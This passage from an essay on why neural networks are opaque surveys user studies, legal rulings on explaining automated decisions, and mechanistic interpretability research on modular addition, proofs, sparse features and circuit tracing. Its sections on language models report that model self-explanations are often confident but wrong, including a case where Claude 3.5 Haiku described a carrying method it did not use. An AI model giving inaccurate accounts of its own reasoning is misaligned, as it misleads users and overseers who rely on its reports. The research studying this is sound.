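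Lage and colleagues wrote the rules by hand and varied them in three ways: how long they were, how often they repeated the same conditions, and how many new concepts they contained. A new concept was a combination of conditions that other rules relied on. The analysis includes only 367 of the 900 people recruited, mainly because others failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already use such rules fairly well.

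Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, while each new concept added about six. Going from two lines to ten therefore added about nine seconds, and going from one new concept to five added about 24. Repeating conditions made no significant difference.

Lage and colleagues found that people were slower when a new concept had a name than when it was written out in full wherever a rule used it. The difference was about 8 seconds in the food questions and 13 in the medical ones. The researchers had expected names to make people faster. The slowdown fits what psychologists have found about chunks, which save effort only once they are familiar. Labels for features inside a network may have the same problem, since a label helps little until readers have learned what it covers.

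None of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people took longer over harder rules. But people were less accurate when judging the effect of a change than when working out an answer from scratch, as in the experiment by Slack and colleagues. In the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer to a question about a change were about a fifth to a quarter of the odds for a question answered from scratch.

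### Do explanations help people predict a network?

The models in these experiments were simple enough to show in full. For a larger network, people usually get an explanation of part of its behaviour instead. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether five kinds of explanation helped people predict what a neural network would do.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or not, and another predicted from census-style records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

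In the forward test, the students first studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. Then they studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the network's output, with or without an explanation, and predicted the output for an altered version of that input. Hase and Bansal balanced the examples between cases the network got right and cases it got wrong, so that students couldn't succeed just by giving the true answer.

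Without explanations, the students correctly predicted 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for the income data. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both datasets.

| Explanation | Reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (a simple linear model fitted near one input) | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
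| Anchor (a rule that nearly always gives the same output) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype (the most similar typical case) | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
| Decision boundary (a few edits that flip the output) | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| All four together | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only the two figures in bold are statistically significant. They are weak evidence, because with 20 comparisons at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about one significant figure. But the margins of error are around ten points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

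The last row is the most direct evidence on whether people benefit from seeing more. Students who received all four explanations at once did not clearly improve on either dataset, although they rated this combination among the best. In general, the ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped, which is another reason to be careful with what people say about their own understanding.

### What small models can tell us about large ones

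All these models were tiny by current standards, except the two networks in Hase and Bansal's experiment. The apartment formulas contained three or nine numbers. Slack and colleagues describe their network as having one hidden layer of three units, though their worksheet shows two such layers. With two hidden layers and five inputs, it would still have only 34 parameters, far fewer than even Burrell's digit network.

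Slack and colleagues call their tasks a lower bound, meaning that a model should not count as interpretable if people can't do even these tasks with it. It also seems safe to conclude that if people with a complete worksheet can't predict the effect of a small change in a network with 34 parameters or fewer, they can't do so for a larger network from a printout of its parameters. This applies to people with half an hour, no special training and little reason to care about the answer. An engineer who spends months on one network may do far better.

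The results also cast doubt on the idea that people would understand networks if they had better memories. The apartment formula with two features put almost no load on memory, yet seeing it made people worse at catching an obvious error. Participants in the network experiment had every intermediate result in front of them, but they seem not to have known which numbers to look at, such as the zeros in the last hidden layer. People can be taught where to look, at least for a small network.

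### Predicting language models

Nobody can usefully read all the parameters of a language model, so recent experiments test explanations instead, often ones that the model itself writes. Researchers use a version of Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, in which they show a predictor the model's answer to one prompt, with or without the explanation, and ask what the model would do with an altered prompt. If the explanation identifies what drove the answer, it should make the predictions more accurate.

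*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as predictors, and treats the test as a measure of how useful an explanation is. An explanation can be useful without being faithful. A model might give a reason that played no part in its computation but happens to match how it usually answers, and this would help someone predict its answers.

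Explanations seem to help more on some tasks than others. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that explanations improved predictions of how a model would summarise news but left a lot of room for improvement on medical suggestions. They think testing explanations this way may suit tasks that depend on skill better than those that depend on knowledge. This makes sense, because if a model's explanation is that it puts the main event first, readers can expect it to do the same with the next article, while its reason for suggesting one treatment may reveal little about what it would suggest for another illness.

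The most recent results are more discouraging. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examines explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, using five language models of very different strengths as predictors. The explanations came from two models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, and neither model's explanations improved on what the predictors could work out from the transcript alone. Additional training produced explanations that helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones less accurate. The trained models' explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would have changed their behaviour, and these claims were often wrong.

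Since the predictors were AI systems, this experiment does not measure human understanding, but it does help locate the difficulty. A strong language model can take in a long transcript at once and is not limited to about four chunks, but it still could not use these explanations to predict the behaviour, probably because they were wrong or left out what mattered. If so, better human memory would not have helped either.

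A language model's account of its own reasons also differs from the formula in the apartment experiments. People used that formula badly, but it was exactly what the model computed. The language model's account is another output of the network, and it can be easy to read but false.

### Does a formula count as an explanation in law?

The difference between disclosing a model and explaining it also arose in an Austrian court case. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. According to the Swiss banking-law website CDBF, the Administrative Court of Vienna thought the customer had a right to information including the mathematical formula behind her score.

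The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in February 2025. The case concerns people's right under European data protection law to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

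In paragraph 59, the court held that a company cannot satisfy the law merely by handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* points out that this goes further than earlier guidance from European regulators, which had said only that a company need not disclose the full algorithm.

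The court was interpreting a legal duty and did not rely on experiments, but its view fits the evidence from Slack and colleagues. Their worksheet described every step in detail, yet people who completed it could not say what would have changed the answer. The judgment suggests that it may be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A company can often find this out with little effort, even for a large network, by changing the customer's income in the input and running the model again, so the customer does not have to work it out.

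This kind of explanation does not let the customer check whether the company ran the model correctly, so she has to rely on the company. Slack and colleagues imagine a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a model. The lawyer wants to verify the calculation and also to argue about what would have changed the score. To verify the calculation, the lawyer or a hired expert needs the formula. The court did not make trade secrets an absolute barrier to such a check. CDBF reports that a company may still have to give protected information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

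## How far can a network be reduced to something a person can follow?

Telling a customer which change would have altered her credit score explains one output of a model. To understand the model more generally, people need a description of its computation that is accurate and short enough to follow. If such descriptions exist for large networks, the number of elements and the limits of human memory would matter less.

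Søgaard compares the task to summarising a book. A one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* leaves out a great deal, and a half-page summary leaves out more. Similarly, a summary of a network can be brief or faithful, but it usually has to give up some of one to gain more of the other. If $f$ is the network and $g$ the summary, he proposes looking for the $g$ that minimises a weighted sum such as

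$$D(f, g) + \lambda\,|g|$$

where $D$ measures how far the summary departs from the network, $|g|$ is the length of the summary, and λ sets how much accuracy the reader will give up for brevity. The digit network is a perfectly faithful summary of itself, but it has 1,885 parameters. "It always answers 7" is very short, but wrong about most images.

Søgaard points out that researchers can often delete 19 of every 20 parameters with only a small loss of performance. For a network with a million parameters, this leaves 50,000, still far too many for a person to follow. He is more hopeful about training a small network to imitate a large one, since small networks can often reproduce much of a large one's behaviour.

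However, two networks can give the same answers by different methods, so a good imitation may reveal little about how the original works. Faithfulness, as defined earlier, requires $D$ to compare the computations and not only the outputs. Length is also hard to measure. In the experiments by Lage and colleagues, a new concept slowed readers down about as much as six extra lines, so $|g|$ should probably count new concepts as well as symbols.

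### A network that adds on a clock

Researchers have summarised a few small networks almost completely. The best-known example does modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to do this on a "clock" with 113 hours. The network has one attention layer, one layer of 512 hidden units and about 227,000 parameters in total. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it learned to add nearly all the others correctly.

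Nobody told the network about clocks or circles, but it learned to use them. For two numbers $a$ and $b$, it does roughly the following:

1. It converts each number into a position on a circle, given by a cosine and a sine. The number $a$ becomes $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency.
2. The attention layer and the hidden units multiply these values together to get the position of the sum, using the identity $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$ and a similar one for the sine.
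3. For each possible answer $c$, the last part of the network computes $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. This is 1, its highest possible value, when $c$ is the right answer.
4. The network does this for five frequencies at once, adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest total.

A 12-hour clock shows why more than one frequency helps. For 10 + 3, a frequency of 1 gives the correct answer, 1 o'clock, a score of 1. But it gives 2 o'clock a score of cos 30°, or 0.87, so a small error could change the result. A frequency of 5 moves five hours round the circle for each step, so it gives 2 o'clock a score of cos 150°, or −0.87. When the scores from both frequencies are added, the correct answer gets 2 and the best wrong answer gets 1. The problem with a single frequency is worse on a 113-hour clock, where the best wrong answer gets 99.8% of the correct answer's score.

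Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies with a Fourier transform, a standard way of splitting a pattern into waves, and then tested whether the network relied on them. A formula with five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores (113 for each pair of numbers). Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the network's error substantially, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. They also replaced the values of 433 hidden units with simple formulas that each used a single frequency, which increased the error by only 3% and changed none of the answers.

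This is about the best summary of a network so far. Anyone who knows some trigonometry can remember "it adds angles, at five speeds" and use this to predict the effect of altering the network. The summary isn't perfectly faithful, because the cleaned-up version did the sums slightly better than the network did. The network must contain something else that makes its answers slightly worse.

The summary also helped explain the training. The network memorised its examples early on but did badly on new pairs until about round 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network could do at each stage using only the five frequencies, and found that the method had been forming gradually since about round 1,400. The jump came when training removed the memorised answers. They still can't say which pairs of numbers produced a particular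 weight, but they can describe what the training was doing overall.

This success may not carry over to other networks. Mathematicians already understood modular addition and had names for all the parts of the method. Nanda and colleagues say that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks.

### The same sums by another method

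Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add on a clock with 59 hours. Some networks used the method just described, called the Clock. Others, which gave both numbers equal and constant attention, used a different method, called the Pizza.

A Pizza network also puts the two numbers on a circle, but then it takes the point halfway between them. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoints for 12 and 1, for 11 and 2, and for 5 and 8 all lie on one line through the centre. Each of these pairs adds up to 13, which is 1 on a clock. Every sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

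The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. With 59 hours no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are close. The formulas for the two methods differ in just this respect:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \big|\cos(w(a-b)/2)\big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

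The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one Pizza network to a single circle, it got 33% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91%, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others. A Clock network restricted to three circles got every sum right.

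Small changes to the network's width or the strength of its attention switched it from one method to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, and others used more complicated methods. All these networks had learned the same task from the same kind of data, yet a short, convincing explanation of how a Clock network adds would be wrong for a Pizza network.

Even the account of the Pizza networks was incomplete. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the Clock formula matched the total scores of a supposed Pizza network better than the Pizza formula did (R² of 0.98 against 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match). Its hidden units mostly follow the Pizza method, but each also responds weakly to a second frequency, usually twice its main one. This second response supports the right answer when the two numbers are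 nearly opposite, where the Pizza method is weak. Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles that could make up for this weakness, but thought the circles did not contribute significantly to the final predictions.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single method. The paper compares this method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders because each one narrows down the possibilities. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each hidden unit responds to a group of answers that are close together when one counts round the clock in steps of a certain size, and the overlap between the groups identifies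 the answer. This account predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock, and the paper's experiments on several kinds of network agree with it.

Both papers may be right. The description by McCracken and colleagues covers more networks because it leaves out how each one combines the two numbers. A reader needs that detail to know which sums are difficult for a Pizza network, but not to know what the networks have in common. The best summary therefore depends on its purpose, even for a network that only does clock arithmetic.

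### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Researchers could easily fool themselves about how well they understand a network. One way to check is to ask what they can prove about it. To prove that a network is accurate without understanding it, they have to run it on every possible input. If they know how it works, they can prove this for many inputs at once.

The rectifier described earlier, which switches on only when all 64 pixels are black, is a simple example. Testing it on every black-and-white image would take 2⁶⁴ runs. But we can prove in one line what it does on all of them. Its weights are all 1 and its bias is −63, so a single white pixel lowers the total to 0 or less and the unit stays off.

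Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this idea into a measure. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give larger numbers more attention, multiplying it by about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copy whatever they attend to. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies that relied on this explanation to different degrees. They compared each proof's length, measured in operations, with the accuracy it could guarantee. The table gives three of the proofs, along with the time a person would need to work through each at one operation per second.

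| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Time by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 4.5 million years |
| Treat the network as three separate paths | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 13 months |
| Use the explanation of each path as well | about 2²¹ | 70.2% | 24 days |

These are Søgaard's two quantities in a form a computer can check. A shorter proof is a briefer account of the network, and a higher guarantee shows a more faithful one. A plausible but wrong explanation will not produce a short proof with a high guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that researchers can use the method to assess explanations they found in other ways.

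The guarantee fell to 70%, although the networks were 99.9% accurate, mainly because the explanation left out small effects that each part of the network also has. Nobody can explain these effects, so a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. Suppose there are 100 unexplained terms and each can move a score up or down by 0.1. If their directions are random, they usually move the score by about 1 in total. Without information about the directions, a proof has to allow for 10. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to proofs about larger models.

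Yip and colleagues had the same problem with the hidden units of the Pizza networks. Earlier work had described what goes into these units and what comes out, but had only checked the step in between by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues found that each unit acts like a thin rectangle under a curve, so that adding up the units approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \varphi\right)\right]\cos(wc + 2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

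Each hidden unit has its own angle φ, and the angles are spread fairly evenly round the circle. The sum over the actual units differed from the exact integral by 3% to 5%, but the best bound on this difference that the researchers could prove quickly was between 48% and 70%. They attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of why the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel out.

Proof length is a useful measure of how much the researchers' explanation simplifies the network, but it does not measure what a person understands. The shortest proof in the table still takes two million operations, and nobody would read it. The explanation people remember is the sentence about attending to large numbers and copying them.

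### Features and circuits in larger networks

The networks discussed so far each do one small task. For larger networks, researchers have usually tried to explain one part or one output at a time.

The philosopher of science Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, discusses an early example from OpenAI. In 2021, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied how an image classifier called InceptionV1 detects curves. They traced the weights back from the curve-detecting units and sorted the earlier units into families. The first layers respond to simple striped patterns, later layers combine these into short lines, and the layers after that combine the lines into curves. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow this description, and found that its curve detectors behaved much like the originals. This is a demanding test, because anything important missing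 from the description would also have been missing from the rebuilt circuit. But explaining how the network detects this one kind of shape took a great deal of work.

In language models, single units are poor building blocks for an explanation, because one unit often takes part in representing many features. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's values as a combination of a few patterns from a long list. If $h$ is the list of values in the layer, $d_i$ is a pattern and $z_i$ is its strength, a standard version of the method minimises

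$$\Big\|\,h - \sum_i z_i d_i\,\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises departures from the original values, and the second penalises using many patterns at once. This is the same kind of trade-off as Søgaard's, except that a computer makes it for every token.

Trenton Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used this method on a layer of 512 units in a small language model. Rabiza reports that they found more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A person who rated features and units without knowing which was which found the features much easier to interpret. Researchers can also choose how many features to extract, from a short list that gives a coarse picture of the layer to a longer one that makes finer distinctions.

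Replacing a layer's 512 units with 4,000 features makes the layer as a whole longer to describe, but it shortens the description of any single computation because only a few features are active on any one token. Sparse features are therefore more useful for explaining why the model gave a particular output than for understanding the model as a whole.

Identifying features does not explain how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, addresses this by replacing the MLP layers of a language model with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them. Researchers can then trace which features influence which others on a particular prompt and draw the result as a diagram, called an attribution graph. A companion paper applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. According to the programmer Willison (2025), in *27th March 2025*, it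 showed, for example, that the model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

One of the prompts in the companion paper asked for the sum of 36 and 59. The graph showed two paths working in parallel. One computed the approximate answer, while the other computed only its last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. If the first path puts the answer between 88 and 97, the only possibility that ends in 5 is 95. The model's own explanation was easy to read but did not match this computation. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the 1.

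The two-path explanation is brief, and most people can understand it at once. But Anthropic's researchers said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published were successes. A person needed a few hours to understand the graph for even a short prompt. At three hours per token, explaining a 500-token answer would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work.

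The graphs also leave out much of the computation. The replacement only approximates the original layers, so each graph includes error terms for whatever the features do not capture. The method takes the model's attention as given, so it does not explain why the model attended to one earlier word instead of another. If the attention determined the answer, the graph may show how information moved without showing why. The researchers could check parts of a graph by suppressing a feature in the original model and seeing whether the output changed as predicted. This gives good evidence for the parts they tested, but not for the computation the graph omits.

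Another option is to train a network that is easier to summarise in the first place. In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI described small language models with most of their weights kept at zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. For simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to end a piece of text in a computer program, they found small circuits that people could follow. Setting more weights to zero made the circuits easier to read but the models less capable. Using larger models reduced this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The work suggests that complexity is partly a choice made in training, but today's leading models are far larger, so it does not yet show that capable models could do without it.

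### When several explanations fit

The Clock and the Pizza explain different networks, but several explanations can also fit a single network. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions. The networks were so small that the researchers could list and test every candidate explanation. They often found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour. A single circuit could also have more than one interpretation, and more than one algorithm could match the network's internal values.

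This problem differs from the difficulty of searching for circuits, because here the researchers had completed the search. A faster computer would not have reduced the number of explanations they found. Better human memory would not have helped, because each explanation was already simple enough to understand.

It is unclear how much this matters. Two circuits may fit equally well because the network does the same thing twice, in which case both are correct but incomplete. They may also be alternative descriptions of one process, for example at different levels of detail. The problem is more serious when two explanations fit every input tried so far but give different predictions for new ones. A researcher can look for an input or an intervention for which the predictions differ. If there is none, the choice between the explanations makes no difference to predicting or controlling the network,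 though it may still matter to someone who wants to know how the network really works.

The criteria in these tests are also fairly weak. The more parts of the network an explanation has to match, the fewer explanations are likely to pass. Nanda and colleagues examined the weights, the hidden units and the scores, and found evidence of the same five frequencies in all of them. If they had only required an explanation to reproduce the network's answers, any correct method of adding would have passed.

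### Letting AI systems do the reading

If explaining one answer takes months, the obvious solution is to automate most of the work. Bricken and colleagues gave a language model examples of text that activated one of their features, and it wrote a short description of the feature. Another model then used the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to new text. These predictions were more accurate for features than for single units.

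This is a version of the prediction tests in the previous section, with a feature in place of the whole network and an AI system in place of the student. It catches descriptions that are too vague or wrong. But it tests only a description of when a feature is active, and a feature might be active on legal language without affecting what the model writes about the law. To check for an effect, someone has to change the feature's strength and see whether the output changes.

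Automated labels save labour, but a person can't read a million labels any more than a million weights. The AI system would also have to choose which labels matter for the question at hand and summarise the rest, and people would then depend on its choice. Checking such a summary is easier than writing one if its predictions are specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, anyone can test the claim that removing the second paragraph of a letter will change the model's answer. The claim that the model considered the letter's tone is harder to test because it could fit almost any output.

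Some of what a network uses may also have no short description in terms people already know. Rabiza distinguishes between revealing how a system works and enabling people to make sense of it, and notes that networks often rely on subtle or very abstract features that people may be unable to understand. People could instead try to learn the network's concepts. In a study published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues attempted this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess better than any human. They searched its internal values for patterns that corresponded to strategic ideas, and kept those that were unusual in human games and that another program could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated the ideas, along with AlphaZero's moves, and did better on new positions of the same kind than they had before.

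This suggests that people can learn some machine concepts that are unfamiliar to them. In terms of working memory, the grandmasters may have gained a few new chunks. But the sample was only four people, and some of their improvement could have come from practice with unusual positions. They were also among the best players in the world and already knew thousands of related patterns. They learned to find AlphaZero's moves, but not how its network computes them. Teaching a doctor the patterns in a network that reads X-rays would probably be much harder, because nobody has spent a lifetime learning the features such a network uses.

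### Does the interpreter need interpreting?

All the methods for large networks use another algorithm to interpret the network, and many of these algorithms are neural networks themselves. Durán and Jongsma's objection to heatmaps, that the tool is as opaque as the network, therefore applies to these methods too. The general form of the objection concerns an algorithm A, such as a skin cancer classifier, and an "interpretable predictor" P, which describes how A works. P might report that A relies on the size, shape and colour of a mole. But for all the user knows, P has ignored variables that matter or grouped things in a misleading way. To be justified in trusting P, the user would have to show that P is transparent, which would apparently require another interpreter, and so on without end.

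The argument is right that we can't trust the output of a sparse autoencoder or a label-writing language model just because the tool produced it. The autoencoder is itself a trained network, and the language model is at least as opaque as the network it describes. But people can often check a claim without understanding how it was produced. If P's output indicates that A relies on the colour of a mole, a researcher can alter the colour in many photographs, keeping size and shape the same, and see whether A's diagnoses change. The result is evidence for or against the claim whether P is a one-line formula or an opaque network.

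Rabiza defends explanations of this kind using the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which one thing causes another if an intervention on the first changes the second. Researchers can intervene on a network far more easily than on most things scientists study, because they can change any number inside it, leave everything else unchanged and run it again as often as they like. Nanda and colleagues intervened by removing frequencies from the scores, and Cammarata and colleagues did so by rebuilding the curve detector.

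Checking by intervention can also reveal the errors that Durán and Jongsma worry about. If P ignores a variable that matters, changing that variable will change A's output when P predicts no change. But researchers have to think of trying that variable, and a large network has too many to try them all. Other parts of the network may also compensate for the change, as McGrath and colleagues found with whole layers, so an intervention that has no effect does not prove that the changed part was irrelevant. And if two explanations make the same predictions, testing those predictions cannot decide between them.

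A defender of the regress argument might reply that the intervention needs interpreting too. Someone has to decide whether the altered photograph differs only in colour, and whether the altered network is still enough like the original for the test to be informative. Scientists face these difficulties with every experiment, and usually deal with them by running further experiments. They can learn from a microscope without a complete account of how it works, as long as they can check some of what it shows in other ways.

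People can therefore justify an explanation despite the regress, but only by testing A, not by how P's output looks. Tests of the mole's colour can justify the belief that A uses colour on photographs like those tested, but not the belief that A is transparent, because most of its computation may remain unexplained. For the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, Gross and colleagues could replace the tests with a proof that covers every input. Nobody can yet do this for a commercial language model, so the evidence for an explanation is limited to the interventions that people have tried.

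## Are there really two sources, or one mismatch?

Describing a network as adding angles at five speeds made it easier to understand without removing any of its parameters or improving anyone's memory. This doesn't fit easily with an account that divides opacity into a part due to the algorithm and a part due to people. Burrell instead describes a single mismatch between how networks compute and how people reason. Others attribute opacity mostly to one source. Søgaard argues that networks are hard to read because of their size, while some philosophers think that part of their opacity has nothing to do with human limits.

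### Adding one property at a time

Søgaard considers five properties that writers have blamed for the opacity of deep networks:

- Size: they have a great many parameters.
- Continuity: they compute with numbers that vary smoothly, not just with yes and no.
- Nonlinearity: doubling an input need not double the output.
- Instrumentality: their internal variables have no defined meaning.
- Incrementality: they learn from small batches of data that arrive in a particular order.

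Søgaard uses the test described earlier, adding one property at a time to a small decision tree or naive Bayes classifier to see whether the model becomes inference-opaque. Removing one property from a network would be a poor test because the other causes of opacity would remain. Similarly, if a book is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences, shortening the sentences will not make it easy.

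Continuity does not make a neural network opaque, because naive Bayes already works with probabilities. Nonlinearity does not either, since decision trees are nonlinear. One of his trees outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for blue cylinders and red boxes. No weighted sum of colour and shape can do this, yet the rule is easy to follow. He addresses instrumentality by comparing a hidden unit to mass, which physicists treat as one quantity although it is the product of volume and density.

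His argument about incrementality is more unusual. By an extremely unlikely coincidence, a random draw of starting weights could produce exactly the same network as a long period of training. The two networks would be equally hard to read, so a network's history can't affect its inference-opacity. (It does affect training-opacity, as discussed earlier.)

The remaining factor is size, which Søgaard argues can make even a naive Bayes classifier hard to read. Someone might object that a classifier with a million parameters is still easy to read, because each word counts separately and a reader can go through them one by one. Søgaard replies with film reviews of increasing length. A 50-word review may contain four positive words and two negative ones, and a 100-word review eight and four. A person can still say that these eight words outweigh those four, but as reviews get longer, the number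 of words that matter exceeds what fits in short-term memory.

Søgaard's argument for size is therefore also an argument about human limits. The classifier adds up evidence the same way for long and short reviews, but the explanation for a long review is too long for the reader. Someone using Durán's division would have to list size, the one property Søgaard considers sufficient for opacity, under both sources.

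The test would also miss two properties that are harmless separately but cause opacity together. Adding one property at a time to a simple model is like scoring each input of "$a$ and $b$" by switching it on alone, which gives both a score of 0. Søgaard anticipates this objection and replies that some models that people usually consider transparent, such as certain collections of decision trees, combine size with instrumentality and incrementality. He has also found no example in the literature of a model that is both small and inference-opaque, and proposes as a bold hypothesis that there are none. But this leaves open whether size increases opacity more in a nonlinear model than in a linear one.

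### Too long for a person or too hard for a computer

Suppose a linear model has a million yes/no inputs, with weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 250,000. If every input is 1, the total is about 500,000, so the model outputs 1. To find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees this output, a computer can sort the weights and add them from the largest down until the sum reaches 250,000, which takes about a second. The set contains about 293,000 inputs, and a person reading one per second would need more than three days to read them all.

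A multilayer network can have the opposite problem. If four pixels out of a million are enough to determine its output, a person can understand that answer at a glance, but a computer may be unable to find the four pixels in a reasonable time because the search is NP-hard. The table separates the difficulty of finding the answer from the difficulty of understanding it, for the task of finding the smallest sufficient set of inputs.

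| Model | Too hard for a computer to find? | Too long for a person to take in? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, three inputs | no | no | nothing needed |
| Linear, a million different weights | no | yes | a better memory |
| Multilayer, four of a million pixels are enough | yes, in the worst case | no | a better search |
| Multilayer, 300,000 of a million pixels needed | yes, in the worst case | yes | both |

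"Complexity" can mean either difficulty. Søgaard's long film reviews illustrate only the one in the second row. His test could not detect the search problem in the third row, because he enlarges models whose inputs have a fixed ranking or whose rules a reader can follow from the top. So he is right that size is enough to make a model opaque, but large networks may also be opaque for a reason that doesn't apply to large linear models.

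### Which steps does a reader have to know?

Humphreys defines a process as opaque to someone who doesn't know all of its relevant elements. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that this definition leads to a dilemma when applied to a climate simulation that predicted a 0.44-metre rise in sea level between 1990 and 2100. If the elements are large steps, such as the state of the simulated climate at a given time, they clearly matter, but there are few of them and scientists can read their results in the output. If the elements are single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Either way, the simulation does not count as opaque, although Humphreys meant the definition to cover it.

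In 2018, Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a repair, in which a process is opaque to someone who can't access and survey all the steps of the justification. They took the idea of surveying from a debate about the four-colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. The proof required a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations, so no mathematician could go through it by hand. Their definition avoids the dilemma, because nobody can check a whole climate simulation by hand, however they divide it into steps.

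The repaired definition leaves out whether a person can explain the network's output. Someone can check every step of the digit network's forward pass in just over an hour and still be unable to say why it classified a smudge as a 7. The definition counts this network as not opaque because a person can check it in that time.

Beisbart makes the same objection using an imaginary super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant computation in a simulation and has checked them all. Susan may know that a variable exceeded 1 at some step, and that three variables had certain values one step earlier, without realising that the second fact explains the first. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one computation had gone differently. People who correctly completed the network worksheet in the experiment by Slack and colleagues were in a similar position.

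Beisbart concludes that a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists who have just set it up and applied it find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. For him, understanding includes being able to work out how a change to the model would alter the outcome, and what change would produce a particular different outcome. For example, someone who understood the climate simulation could say what to change to get a rise of 0.32 metres instead of 0.44. This definition makes opacity a matter of degree, a view San Pedro also defends in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*.

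One objection is that scientists can find out what a change would do by running the simulation again. Beisbart replies that this takes a lot of computing time. He cites a measurement in which a low-resolution climate model took about four hours to simulate one month on one processor, so 400 simulated years would take more than two years. This reply doesn't work for the digit network, which a computer can run many thousands of times a second. Whether the network is opaque may then depend on whether the reader is a person alone or a person with a computer, which Beisbart leaves open. Even with a computer, the person has to think of the right changes to try.

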